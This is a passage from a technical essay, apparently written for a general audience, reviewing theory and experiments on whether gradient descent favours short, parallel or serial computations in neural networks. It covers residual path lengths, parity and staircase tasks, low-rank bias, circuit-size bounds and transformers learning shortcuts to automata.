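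The short paths may already exist before training. The networks in these experiments used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current batch. De and Smith (2020) show in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* that, at initialisation, batch normalisation shrinks each block's contribution relative to the link round the block by a factor of about the square root of the depth. For 54 blocks the factor is about 7, and the one-number model then gives a weighted mean path length of about 6 blocks at initialisation.

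*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) finds that short paths dominate at first and longer ones gain weight during training, mostly through the scaling factors inside batch normalisation. This fits the rough figures above, in which the mean path length is about 6 blocks at the start and about 11 in the trained network. It also complicates the idea that SGD favours short paths, because on this account short paths dominate at the start due to the architecture, and SGD then shifts weight towards longer ones.

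### No credit for part of a chain

The other proposed reason, which does not depend on small weights, is that gradient descent favours solutions made of parts that are each useful on their own. If a solution lowers the loss only when all its parts are in place, the gradient gives little guidance towards any one of them. In 2023, researchers on an AI safety mentoring programme described this idea on LessWrong as the low-hanging fruit prior.

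They compare two solutions that reach the same loss. The first has two circuits, each of which needs 10 correct parameters and lowers the loss on its own. The second needs only 15 correct parameters, but all of them must be right before the loss falls. If each parameter is a yes-or-no choice and training is a blind search, finding 10 correct choices takes about $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ trials, and doing so twice takes 2,048. Finding 15 at once takes about $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. The search therefore finds the first solution 16 times sooner, even though its description is longer (20 choices instead of 15).

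The researchers expect this kind of search, which does not look for the shortest description, to produce collections of shallow circuits and rules of thumb. They say this makes them more inclined to expect networks to favour modularity and parallelism over depth.

Their main experiment used images that combined an MNIST digit with one of ten small patterns. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so a network could classify the images by reading either one. They designed the two tasks to be about equally complex. The network learned both at comparable rates, and the digit reader seemed more stable than the pattern reader. They could move the weights in a direction that disabled the pattern reader and left the digit reader almost untouched. This raised the loss on the full task, but by much less than it raised the pattern reader's own loss, so the trained network had been using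 both.

This supports the claim that networks learn several useful circuits when they can, and it holds for the final network as well as for the order of learning. It is weak evidence about depth, because neither way of reading the images is known to need more serial steps than the other. The researchers also studied a small transformer that learned addition modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. Its circuits formed in sequence, but two or three often appeared together, which the researchers note would be unlikely under a purely greedy search.

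*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data with several features of differing difficulty, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest. Randomising all the complex features left their score at a perfect 1.00, while randomising the simple one reduced it to about 0.5, the same as guessing. These scores were measured after training, so the networks still did not rely on the complex features by the end.

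The two-path calculation suggests why both outcomes occur. Two paths of equal length that start from equal weights grow together, and each fits half the target. If one path learns much faster, it removes the error before the other has grown. This suggests that a short solution would exclude a longer one only if it learns much faster and can fit the data on its own.

The LessWrong researchers add that gradient descent can still produce a highly serial algorithm if each new step lowers the loss when it is learned. Once a network has learned enough useful parallel circuits, new circuits can take their outputs as inputs and improve the answer a little further, and this can happen repeatedly.

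By that test, the tree for composing eight permutations has no advantage over the chain. If the permutations are random and independent, composing seven of them correctly gives no information about the final answer, because the eighth could make it any of the 120 possible permutations. Partial results in the tree are just as uninformative. If a network that can learn either algorithm tends to learn the tree on such a task, that tendency would need another explanation.

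### Parities and staircases

The best-studied task with no partial credit is composing permutations of two objects. Each permutation either swaps the objects or leaves them alone, and the answer depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. In the usual version, called sparse parity, the input is a list of $n$ random values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them, which the learner has to identify. A guess that multiplies all but one of the right values matches the label exactly half the time, the same as a random guess.

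In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, with $n$ up to 30 and $k$ up to 4. The networks learned it, usually after a long period with no visible progress. The number of steps they needed grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$. Known lower bounds imply that gradient methods cannot do much better than this when the labels are slightly noisy.

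Barak and colleagues show that the steep growth with $k$ does not come from blind search. A blind search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of their million runs did. The time a run needed depended mostly on its starting weights and very little on which random batches it saw. Very wide networks also did not learn faster in proportion to their width, as they would have if each unit were one more guess.

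The gradient at the start already differs very slightly between the relevant inputs and the rest. In the case analysed, the difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples. SGD amplifies this difference step by step while the loss stays flat. The trial counts in the low-hanging fruit argument therefore describe how SGD works poorly, although the difficulty of learning several things at once does grow about as steeply as those counts.

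Barak and colleagues also solve a simplified network whose output is a product of $k$ weighted sums. The gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other $k - 1$ relevant weights, as in the network with one weight per layer. For $k \geq 3$, accuracy stays close to chance for nearly all of training. So the two proposed reasons have the same mathematical form in this network, since in both a factor in a product gets hardly any gradient while the other factors are small.

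But no factor in this network depends on the result of another, and a two-layer network can also compute a parity. The difficulty comes from how many inputs must be combined jointly, and a long chain is only one way to require that. If SGD avoids solutions without partial credit, it will avoid some shallow ones as well.

The reverse also happens, and a target with many successive steps can be easy. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared a parity of 10 inputs out of 30 with the function

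$$S_{10}(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

The last term is the parity itself, so fitting this staircase function means learning the parity and nine other terms. They trained the same five-layer residual network on each target by SGD, with the same settings. It learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity alone. The network learned the staircase's terms shortest first, building each on the one before. Once it had $x_1x_2$, it needed only one more input to get $x_1x_2x_3$.

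Nine successive multiplications don't prevent learning if each one lowers the loss, which is the LessWrong caveat in a controlled setting. The experiment examines the order of learning and whether learning succeeds. It does not measure the serial depth of the final solution, and a five-layer network has presumably packed several of the multiplications into one layer. The accompanying proof covers a different procedure, which trains the network one layer at a time, and in that procedure the later layers do build on features from the earlier ones.

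Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn this into a measure they call the leap. Roughly, it is the largest number of new inputs that the learner has to pick up in a single step, if it learns the terms in the best possible order. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the parity of ten inputs has a leap of 10. They conjecture that SGD needs about

$$d^{\,\max(\mathrm{Leap},\,2)}$$

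steps for $d$ inputs, apart from logarithmic factors. With 30 inputs that is 900 for the staircase and about $6 \times 10^{14}$ for the parity. They prove a version for some functions and two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs. The analysis follows the order in which the network picks up its inputs, and the depth of the solution does not enter into the formula.

### Functions that only deep networks can compute

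Some functions need many layers. One example alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ on $2^n$ equal pieces of the interval from 0 to 1, which is about a million pieces when $n = 20$. A network with $n$ layers can compute it by repeatedly folding the interval in half, because each fold doubles the number of pieces. A network with at most $\sqrt{n}$ layers and a reasonable width can hardly beat a constant guess.

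Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent cannot learn this function, even in a deep network that can represent it exactly. At a standard random start, the gradient depends on how well certain slowly varying functions of the input agree with the labels. Such a function has nearly the same value on neighbouring $+1$ and $-1$ pieces, so its agreement with the labels averages out to almost nothing. The gradient is therefore so small that it is effectively zero at ordinary computer precision.

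Their general theorem says that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a target only if some three-layer network approximates it at least slightly better than a trivial guess. This condition limits which targets can be learned, but does not imply that the trained network will be shallow. The staircase function meets it easily because its first term alone gives a better-than-trivial guess, and gradient descent can then learn the later terms.

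The theorem also assumes the exact gradient over all possible data. Malach and colleagues point out that a result for SGD would be much harder to prove, because earlier work shows that SGD on specially constructed networks, using one example at a time, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The width of the theorem's three-layer networks can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so with many inputs the theorem excludes only functions that vary extremely fast.

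An experiment by Barak and colleagues is a counterexample to the stronger principle that deep networks learn only what shallow ones already do well. They trained a deeper network on a parity, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy when SGD trained the layers jointly but never beat a trivial guess when the layers were trained greedily, one at a time.

In the folding example, gradient descent fails to find a long serial solution. But the task has no short solution to find instead, and the network ends up without any solution.

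### Adding units one at a time

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives the most general recent account of why simple solutions come first. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Training that passes close to a series of saddles slows near each one and then moves quickly to the next, which produces the flat stretches and sudden falls in the loss.

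The relevant saddles correspond to smaller networks. If a network with three hidden units is at a point where its gradient is zero, a wider network can compute the same function, for instance with its extra units set to zero, and its gradient there will also be zero. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. Zhang and colleagues show that a wide network can behave like a narrow one during training and gain one or a few effective units at each stage.

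They give two reasons why the units do not all become large at the same time. In linear networks, different directions in the data grow at different exponential rates, so the fastest becomes large while the rest are still small. In networks where a unit's output is quadratic in its weights, which include a simplified form of attention, the unit with the largest starting weights becomes large first. They illustrate this with the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, which is also the growth law for a product of three equal weights. A unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 after 99 time units, while one that starts at 0.009 reaches only 0.083 in the same time.

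This theory is about the order of learning. It applies to the final solution only if the network fits the data before it has gained all its units, since the error is then gone and the network stays simple. Large random starting weights generally prevent the staged pattern, and some common non-linear functions don't produce it even with small starting weights.

More importantly for serial depth, "simple" here means having few units (hidden neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads). Adding a unit to a layer makes a network wider but not deeper. Zhang and colleagues define the saddles for deep networks too, but they analyse the movement between them only in two-layer networks, where every solution has the same number of layers.

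They do suggest that a deep network with residual links might also start using extra layers one at a time as its solution grows more complex. That would be very close to the hypothesis that gradient descent reaches short computations first, but they leave it as an open question. They cite evidence that large transformers keep their performance when researchers remove up to half of the deeper layers and then retrain briefly. Those networks had already finished training, so the result doesn't show whether the layers came into use one after another.

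## Does a preference for small weights favour short circuits?

A preference for small weights acts throughout training, unlike a head start in learning, so it could shape the final solution. Weight decay creates this preference directly. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) notes that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has a similar effect even without weight decay. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower this loss by increasing the margin between the correct class's score and the others. Training then favours weights that produce a large margin for their size, which amounts to preferring small weights at a given margin.

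This preference favours short computations when long ones need a larger sum of squared weights, as they sometimes do. In the network with two paths, whose output is $a_1a_2 + b_1b_2b_3b_4b_5$, the short path needs a sum of at least 2 to output 1 (two weights of 1), and the long path needs at least 5 (five weights of 1). Any mixture of the two needs a larger sum than the short path alone.

The ranking depends on the size of the output, though. To output 100, the short path needs two weights of 10, whose squares sum to 200. The long path needs five weights of about 2.5, whose squares sum to about 31.5. The long path has the smaller sum for any output above about 4.6.

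In a residual network, small weights can favour using more blocks. Consider again the 54 blocks that together double their input, with each block's strength now the product of two weights, since a typical residual block has two layers. The squared weights sum to 2 if one block does all the doubling, but to only 1.4 if all 54 blocks contribute equally. The second solution uses every block but has very short paths, so whether it counts as "shorter" depends on whether we measure blocks used or path length.

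### Low rank in deep networks

Most research on small weights in deep networks concerns rank rather than depth. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can vary. The 100-by-100 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, has rank 100, while a matrix of the same size whose outputs are all multiples of one fixed list has rank 1. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input along different directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

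In trained networks, singular values are often tiny but almost never exactly zero. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, therefore use a smooth version called effective rank. If $\bar\sigma_i$ is the share of singular value $i$ in their total, then

$$\rho = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 1.39. If one of the four makes up 97% of their sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is 0.17.

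Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks of 1 to 16 layers and measured the effective rank of the matrix of similarities between the last layer's outputs for different inputs. Deeper networks had lower effective rank before training. In purely linear networks, this happens because multiplying matrices can never raise the rank and tends to make the singular values less equal. After training, the deeper networks still had lower effective rank, even when all the networks fitted the data perfectly.

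This bias does not depend on gradient descent. Huh and colleagues fitted linear networks with SGD, several other gradient methods and an evolutionary search, and deeper networks ended with lower effective rank every time. The same happened when they drew 100,000 random networks and kept the best, although that method did not reach zero error. They argue that a larger share of a deep network's possible weights gives low-rank outputs, so almost any search is likely to end there. They also started shallow networks from the low-rank distribution of a 32-layer one, and the shallow networks still moved to higher ranks. The number of layers therefore affects rank during training as well as at the start.

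Galanti and colleagues, in their paper on rank minimisation, study the rank of the weight matrices themselves, and there the optimiser does matter. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from a single example is a matrix of rank 1, so a batch of $B$ examples gives an update of rank at most $B$. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks everything that earlier updates left behind. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights and a learning rate $\mu$, each step multiplies the old weights by $1 - 2\mu\lambda$. After $n$ steps, the weight matrix is the sum of a faded remnant of the old one and a recent part of rank at most $nB$. Once the remnant is small enough to ignore, the whole matrix is close to one of rank at most

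$$r = \frac{m B \ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted relative error and $m$ is 1 for a fully connected layer. For a convolutional layer, $m$ is the number of image patches to which the layer applies its filters. The argument assumes that the overall size of the matrix settles down, which Galanti and colleagues confirmed in their experiments.

The formula explains why smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lower the rank, and why the effect needs weight decay. But the numerical bound is very loose. With a batch of 16, a learning rate of 0.1, $\lambda = 5 \times 10^{-4}$ and a 10% error, it allows a rank of about 480,000, far above the width of ordinary layers. To get a bound below the layer width, Galanti and colleagues trained a network 10,000 units wide with batches of 6 and a $\lambda$ sixteen times as large. At an error of 30%,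 the formula then gives a bound of about 7,100.

The measured ranks are better evidence than the bound. They changed in the predicted directions in residual networks, plain convolutional networks, fully connected networks and a small vision transformer. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on rank. SGD with weight decay therefore lowers the rank of weight matrices, but the argument applies to each matrix separately and does not involve how the layers depend on one another.

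### From low rank to low depth

A function with high rank can need less serial depth than one with low rank. The identity map has the highest possible rank but needs no computation. The folding function takes a single number as input, so its rank is at most 1, but it needs either many successive folds or an enormous width.

Huh and colleagues report a case where the low-rank bias works against a very short computation. They trained networks of up to about 60 layers to reproduce linear functions, each of which needs only one matrix multiplication. Shallow networks fitted these functions perfectly, but deep ones did worse as the rank of the target function rose, despite a wide search over training settings. Huh and colleagues accept that poor optimisation may be part of the reason. They also say their claim is about the simplicity of a network's internal outputs, not of the function it computes.

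A limit on the rank of each weight matrix could even favour longer chains. Composing four pairs of permutations in one layer presumably requires a higher rank than composing one pair. If the limit allows only one composition per layer, the tree for eight permutations needs seven layers, just like the chain.

In residual networks, the two measures agree when a block's weight matrices have rank 0, because the block then adds nothing to the signal and is idle. In a plain network, a layer of rank 0 would erase the signal, and an idle layer has to pass on every direction that later layers need. A preference for small weights therefore affects idle layers differently in the two designs.

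Jacot works out the cost of idle layers in plain, fully connected networks. Suppose a function $f$ first compresses its input to $k$ numbers by a function $g$, then computes the output from those numbers by a function $h$. The smallest $k$ for which this is possible is the bottleneck rank of $f$. A network with $L$ layers can compute $g$ in its first $L_g$ layers and $h$ in its last $L_h$, and pass the $k$ numbers along unchanged in between. Each idle layer needs $k$ weights of 1, so the sum of squared weights is

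$$\lVert W\rVert^2 = \mathrm{cost}(g) + k\,(L - L_g - L_h) + \mathrm{cost}(h).$$

As $L$ grows, the middle term dominates, and the cost per layer approaches a limit of at most $k$. Jacot proves this upper bound and a lower bound based on a related notion of rank, and conjectures that the limit equals the bottleneck rank.

The lengths of $g$ and $h$ affect this sum only through how their layers compare with idle ones. Lengthening $g$ by one layer replaces an idle layer, which removes $k$ from the sum. If the squared weights of the new layer also add up to $k$, the sum stays the same. Weight decay in such a network penalises the number of directions carried through the middle, but not directly the number of steps at the ends.

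A preference for small weights can even favour a more complicated computation. Any finite set of distinct training examples has a perfect fit with bottleneck rank 1, since a network can place all the examples at different points on one line and then assign each point its output. Assigning the outputs may need a very jagged function, with a weight penalty that grows with the number of examples. Suppose this fit has a penalty of $L + 1{,}000$ in a network of $L$ layers, while a smoother fit of rank 2 has a penalty of $2L + 50$. The jagged fit has the smaller penalty once the network has more than 950 layers. In a deep enough network, the smaller penalty on idle layers outweighs any fixed extra penalty from more complicated computation at the ends.

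Training may not reach such solutions. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) proves further results about these networks and reports experiments with weight decay at different depths. Deeper networks reached lower ranks, until training failed above 25 layers and left every weight at zero. But no network in the experiments fitted the data with a rank below the data's true rank. Among depths that gave the same rank, adding layers lengthened only the low-rank middle and left the two ends essentially unchanged. This resembles the effective-depth results for plain image classifiers and is the best evidence in this line of work that extra layers go unused, but it doesn't show that the ends are as short as they could be.

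According to an earlier theorem that Galanti and colleagues cite, if a network with $L'$ layers can separate the training data, then the top $L - L'$ layers of the smallest-weight network with $L$ layers have rank at most 2. Jacot describes what seems to be the same result more cautiously, as showing that the weight matrices are almost of rank 1 on average. Either way, the extra layers carry little information, which fits the compression in the tunnels of trained classifiers. But the theorem applies to the global optimum, which SGD may not find.

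### Low rank without weight decay

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, ask whether depth alone lowers rank when training has no weight decay. They replace the lower part of a classifier with freely adjustable features for each example, put $L$ linear layers on top, and train everything with cross-entropy. For ten classes, the equally spaced arrangement of neural collapse takes nine dimensions. Earlier work had shown that lower-rank arrangements are better than this one in deep networks trained with weight decay, and had attributed this to the weight decay.

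Garrod and colleagues show that the multiplication of layers is enough. Scale every matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1. If a matrix has $r$ equal singular values, each is then $1/\sqrt r$. In the product of the $L$ layers and the features, each singular value is $r^{-(L+1)/2}$, so the overall size of the scores is

$$\sqrt r \cdot r^{-(L+1)/2} = r^{-L/2}.$$

With three linear layers and the same size of weights, a rank-2 arrangement gives scores 9.5 times as large as the rank-9 arrangement of neural collapse. With ten layers the factor is about 1,850. The low-rank arrangement has smaller angles between classes, but its larger scores can more than compensate. Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse is not the best solution when there are at least three linear layers and at least four classes, although it remains a local optimum. As the number of layers goes to infinity,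 the best solution in a restricted family places the class averages at the corners of a regular polygon in a plane.

The path of training also favours low rank. Near the start, each singular value $a$ of the table of scores grows roughly as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{2L/(L+1)}.$$

With one layer the exponent is 1, and the ratios between singular values stay constant at this level of approximation. With three layers the exponent is 1.5, so by the time a value that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.1, one that starts at 0.005 has reached only about 0.019, and their ratio has grown from 2 to 5.3. This is a milder form of the growth law that lets short paths overtake long ones.

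Greater width works against low rank. Larger singular values grow faster, but in a very wide network with random starting weights, training at first raises all the relevant ones almost equally, so there is little difference between them to amplify. Garrod and colleagues suggest that this is one reason neural collapse is so common in practice, and that residual links may be another. They also trained a residual network with a non-linear head on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Deeper heads gave scores of lower effective rank, more clearly on MNIST, and wider heads generally gave higher ranks. Lower rank tended to go with worse accuracy on new images.

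Garrod and colleagues' finding does not contradict the need for weight decay in Galanti and colleagues' experiments, because Garrod's group measured the rank of the class scores, while Galanti's group counted how many singular values of the weight matrices exceeded a small threshold. The 2026 theory also assumes that training uses the full data at every step and that the steps are vanishingly small, so it does not include the noise in SGD.

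A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single matrix can, so the low-rank arrangement and neural collapse both need one multiplication to get from features to scores. The solutions in this model differ in rank but have the same serial depth, so the fact that gradient descent reaches one rather than another doesn't show a preference for shorter computation either.

### Circuit size at a given error

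For residual networks, there is a theorem about circuit size itself. Real-valued functions usually have no exact binary circuit, so it measures the number of gates needed at each level of accuracy. Let $C(f, \epsilon)$ be the size of the smallest binary circuit that computes $f$ to within an error of $\epsilon$, and suppose that for some exponent $\gamma$

$$C(f, \epsilon) \le c\,\epsilon^{-\gamma}.$$

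With $\gamma = 3$, this allows eight times as many gates each time the error halves. The smallest possible $c$ then measures how complex the function is over all levels of accuracy. Its $\gamma$-th root is the quantity that the theorem uses:

$$\lVert f\rVert_\gamma = \max_\epsilon\ \epsilon\, C(f,\epsilon)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The theory works when $\gamma > 2$. This range is called the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime because estimating an average by random sampling, the Monte Carlo method, takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. In this regime, the set of functions with small circuits is convex up to a constant factor, where convex means that every average of the set's members also belongs to the set. Such a set would not normally be convex, because the obvious way to average many functions uses a separate circuit for each one, which makes the combined circuit large.

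Sampling avoids this by averaging the circuits of only some of the million functions, picked at random. Rough approximations need few gates, so the sample can include many of them. Fine corrections need many gates, but their values are small, so a few samples estimate their average well enough. When $\gamma > 2$, the finest corrections account for most of the gates, and the total number of gates stays within a constant factor of $\epsilon^{-\gamma}$ no matter how many functions there were. When $\gamma < 2$, the rough approximations account for most of the gates, and the total exceeds that limit. At least one choice of samples must do as well as the average choice, so the final circuit can use that choice and involves no randomness.

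Convexity helps because every local minimum of a convex measure over a convex set is also a global minimum, whereas a gate-by-gate search for the smallest circuit can get stuck in many places. The search is still not quick, because the known way to use convexity directly is to build up a function from a list of basic circuits, and that list grows exponentially with circuit size.

The other half of the theorem concerns a measure of the weights in a ResNet. Suppose block $\ell$ adds $W_\ell\,\sigma(V_\ell x)$ to its input $x$, where $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. Each hidden unit $i$ in the block contributes its incoming weights times its outgoing weights, adjusted for the signals they carry:

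$$r_\ell = \sum_i \Big(\sum_k d_k\,|W_{\ell,ki}|\Big)\Big(\sum_j |V_{\ell,ij}|\,c_j\Big), \qquad R = \Big(\sum_\ell r_\ell^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $c_j$ is the largest size of incoming signal $j$, and $d_k$ reflects how strongly a change in signal $k$ after the block affects the network's output. The first and last matrices of the network add similar terms.

Weight decay is related to $R$ but does not minimise it. For one incoming weight $v$ and one outgoing weight $w$, the smallest value of $v^2 + w^2$ for a given product $vw$ is $2|vw|$, so weight decay also penalises products of weights. But it omits the factors $c_j$ and $d_k$. It therefore penalises a weight that handles a faint signal as much as an equal weight that handles a strong one, while $R$ penalises the first weight less.

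Up to constants, logarithms and small changes to the exponents, the theorem bounds circuit size and $R$ in terms of each other as follows.

- A ResNet with measure $R$ has an approximating circuit of about $(R/\epsilon)^2$ gates. The proof removes most of the weights at random and keeps the influential ones with higher probability.
- A function with circuits of size $N = \epsilon^{-\gamma}$ has an approximating ResNet with $R$ of about $N\epsilon$, provided that the function does not change too abruptly. The proof writes the function as a rough version plus ever finer corrections. The corrections need the largest circuits, but their outputs are small, so their cost in $R$ is lower.

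Going from a circuit to a ResNet and back can therefore square the number of gates. At an error of 0.1 with $\gamma = 3$, the best circuit has about 1,000 gates and the ResNet has an $R$ of about 100. The first bound then guarantees only a circuit with about $(100/0.1)^2 = 1{,}000{,}000$ gates. So minimising $R$ favours small circuits, but the guarantee is weak.

The increase in circuit size may be much smaller for functions made of smooth steps. If each step takes $d$ inputs and has $k$ derivatives, the best exponent is $d/k$ and a ResNet can achieve about $(d+3)/k$. For $d = 10$ and $k = 2$, the best exponent is 5 and the ResNet's is about 6.5, while squaring the circuit size would give 10. At an error of 0.1, an exponent of 6.5 means about 3 million gates and an exponent of 10 means 10 billion.

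### A count that penalises depth

Depth enters this theory through the power of 2/3. The bound from circuits to ResNets uses a modified circuit size, which combines the number of gates $n_\ell$ in each layer in the same way that $R$ combines its blocks:

$$|C|_{2/3} = \Big(\sum_\ell n_\ell^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

For $N$ gates in $L$ equal layers, this comes to $\sqrt{L}\,N$. The table shows this quantity for circuits with almost the same number of operations, where composing two permutations counts as one operation.

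| Circuit | Operations | Layers | Modified size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal layers | 1,024 | 4 | 2,048 |
| 256 equal layers | 1,024 | 256 | 16,384 |
| Tree for 1,024 permutations | 1,023 | 10 | about 2,240 |
| Chain for 1,024 permutations | 1,023 | 1,023 | about 32,700 |

Unlike a penalty on total work, the modified size distinguishes the tree from the chain, and unlike a pure depth penalty, it does not favour the lookup table. For eight permutations, it is about 11.5 for the tree, 18.5 for the chain and $4.3 \times 10^{16}$ for the table. If training minimised something like the modified size, it would favour short circuits as long as they were not too large.

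But the power of 2/3 is probably an artefact of the proof, because it comes from assuming the worst case for how errors add up along a chain. If $L$ equal steps share a total error of $\epsilon$, each may contribute only $\epsilon/L$. At $\gamma = 2$, each step then needs $L^2$ times as many gates as it would with an error of $\epsilon$, so the whole chain needs $L^3$ times as many gates as a single step with that error. The square root of this is $L^{3/2}$, which is the factor the formula for $R$ gives for $L$ equal blocks.

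Exact logical gates do not accumulate errors in this way. When the proof converts a binary circuit into a ResNet, the output's sensitivity to any intermediate value stays below a fixed limit, however deep the circuit is. A better proof might therefore count every gate equally. The tree and the chain would then have equal totals of 1,023, and the theory would predict a preference for small circuits, whether serial or parallel.

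The bound from ResNets to circuits, even with the power of 2/3, limits only the ordinary number of gates. A small $R$ therefore guarantees that a fairly small circuit approximates the function, but not that this circuit is shallow.

The theorem also doesn't cover training. It compares the smallest possible values of two measures, and it remains to be proved that gradient descent reaches a small $R$. The main difficulty is showing that training gets past the saddles. One conjecture is that each escape from a saddle roughly corresponds to learning one more small circuit, much as wide networks gain units one at a time. Gradient descent might then learn a sum of many small circuits circuit by circuit, which would be far easier than finding the whole sum at once.

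Circuits that feed into one another are harder to learn. Earlier results suggest that learning them requires the intermediate steps to correlate with the final answer, as they do in the staircase function. The intermediate steps don't correlate with the final answer in the composition of random permutations, so even a proof for circuits with such correlations would leave open whether SGD finds the tree or the chain.

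## When a task has both a serial and a parallel solution, which is learned?

Theory doesn't settle whether SGD finds the tree or the chain, but researchers can test this by training a network on a task where they know both solutions and checking which one it learned. The result is evidence of a preference only if the network was deep enough to implement both.

### Simulating an automaton in a few layers

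A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. If $q_{t-1}$ is the current state and $\sigma_t$ the next input, the new state is

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

The rule looks serial because each state depends on the one before. A transformer processes the whole sequence at once. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. A transformer with as many layers as inputs could still follow the rule directly, with layer $t$ computing state $t$ (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*). Liu, Ash and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They also want its width to grow at most polynomially, which excludes the lookup table.

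"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" uses divide and conquer to prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Suppose a walker moves along a corridor of four cells, where R means one cell to the right, L means one cell to the left, and a move into a wall does nothing. If the moves are R R L R L L R L, three layers are enough to combine all eight, because each layer can combine neighbouring pairs from the layer before.

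| Layer | Moves combined | Final cell after starting in cell 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R R | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| 1 | L R | 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | L L | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 1 | R L | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| 2 | R R L R | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| 2 | L L R L | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 3 | all eight | 1, 2, 2, 2 |

A walker who starts in cell 1 therefore ends in cell 1. Each intermediate row records where a block of moves would lead from every possible start, rather than the walker's current position, so the network can process the later moves before it has computed where the earlier ones lead.

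The chain needs 8 look-ups, one per move, while the tree needs 28, because it makes 7 compositions of 4 look-ups each. A penalty on total work would therefore favour the chain here, although it favoured neither for permutations.

Some automata have even shallower solutions. A single layer can count the ones in a sequence of zeros and ones by attending equally to all positions, then work out whether the count is odd. The corridor needs only two layers, because the walker's position depends only on the last contact with a wall and the moves since then. A large class of automata, called solvable, can be broken into counters and resettable memories, according to a theorem from algebra. The depth of the resulting network depends on the number of states but not on the length of the sequence. Composing permutations of five objects falls outside this class, and Liu and colleagues show that no constant-depth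 transformer of polynomial width can do it for long sequences unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

To see whether training finds such solutions, they trained transformers built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 19 automata. The sequences had 100 inputs and the networks had 1 to 16 layers. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, though the more complex automata needed deeper networks. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

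The experiment shows that gradient descent can find shortcuts, which is what it was designed to test. In the corridor task, some attention heads located the last wall contact, as the two-layer construction does. The results don't show a preference for shortcuts, because the networks had at most 16 layers for 100 inputs and so couldn't have taken one step per layer. A partly serial solution might have fitted in the simplest cases, since a layer that handled seven binary inputs at a time would need to distinguish only 128 combinations.

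The learned shortcuts were brittle. In the odd-or-even task, half the training inputs were ones on average, and accuracy fell when the share of ones in the test sequences moved away from a half. A solution based on counting explains this, because some counts almost never occur in training. With 100 inputs, each equally likely to be one or zero, the chance of 80 or more ones is about one in two billion, so the network gets practically no examples from which to learn whether 80 is odd or even. The serial chain has only two intermediate values, odd and even, and both occur constantly in training. Liu and colleagues sorted the test sequences by their number of ones and found that the errors occurred at the rare counts.

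Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which reads the inputs one at a time and updates a stored state, did not show this drop. Transformers could match it when they wrote out each intermediate state as text and had attention biased towards recent positions. These changes led them to a serial solution, but they altered both the network and the task, so the result doesn't show which solution transformers would have learned without them.

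### One task and three network designs

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares serial and parallel solutions across different types of network. Each network receives $k$ operations from a group and has to give their combined effect. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be applied one after another, such as permutations or additions on a clock face.

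A network with one hidden layer has to combine all $k$ inputs at once. In this model, each hidden unit adds up its inputs and applies a polynomial to the sum, but the answer depends on products of inputs. Several units have to cooperate to isolate a product, as in the identity

$$z_1 z_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(z_1+z_2)^2 - (z_1-z_2)^2\big],$$

where the unwanted squares cancel. For a product of $k$ inputs, the corresponding formula has $2^k$ terms, one for each choice of signs. Marchetti and colleagues show that the exponential growth is unavoidable in general. For a clock with $n$ hours, their solution needs

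$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$$

hidden units, where $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ is half of $n$, rounded down.

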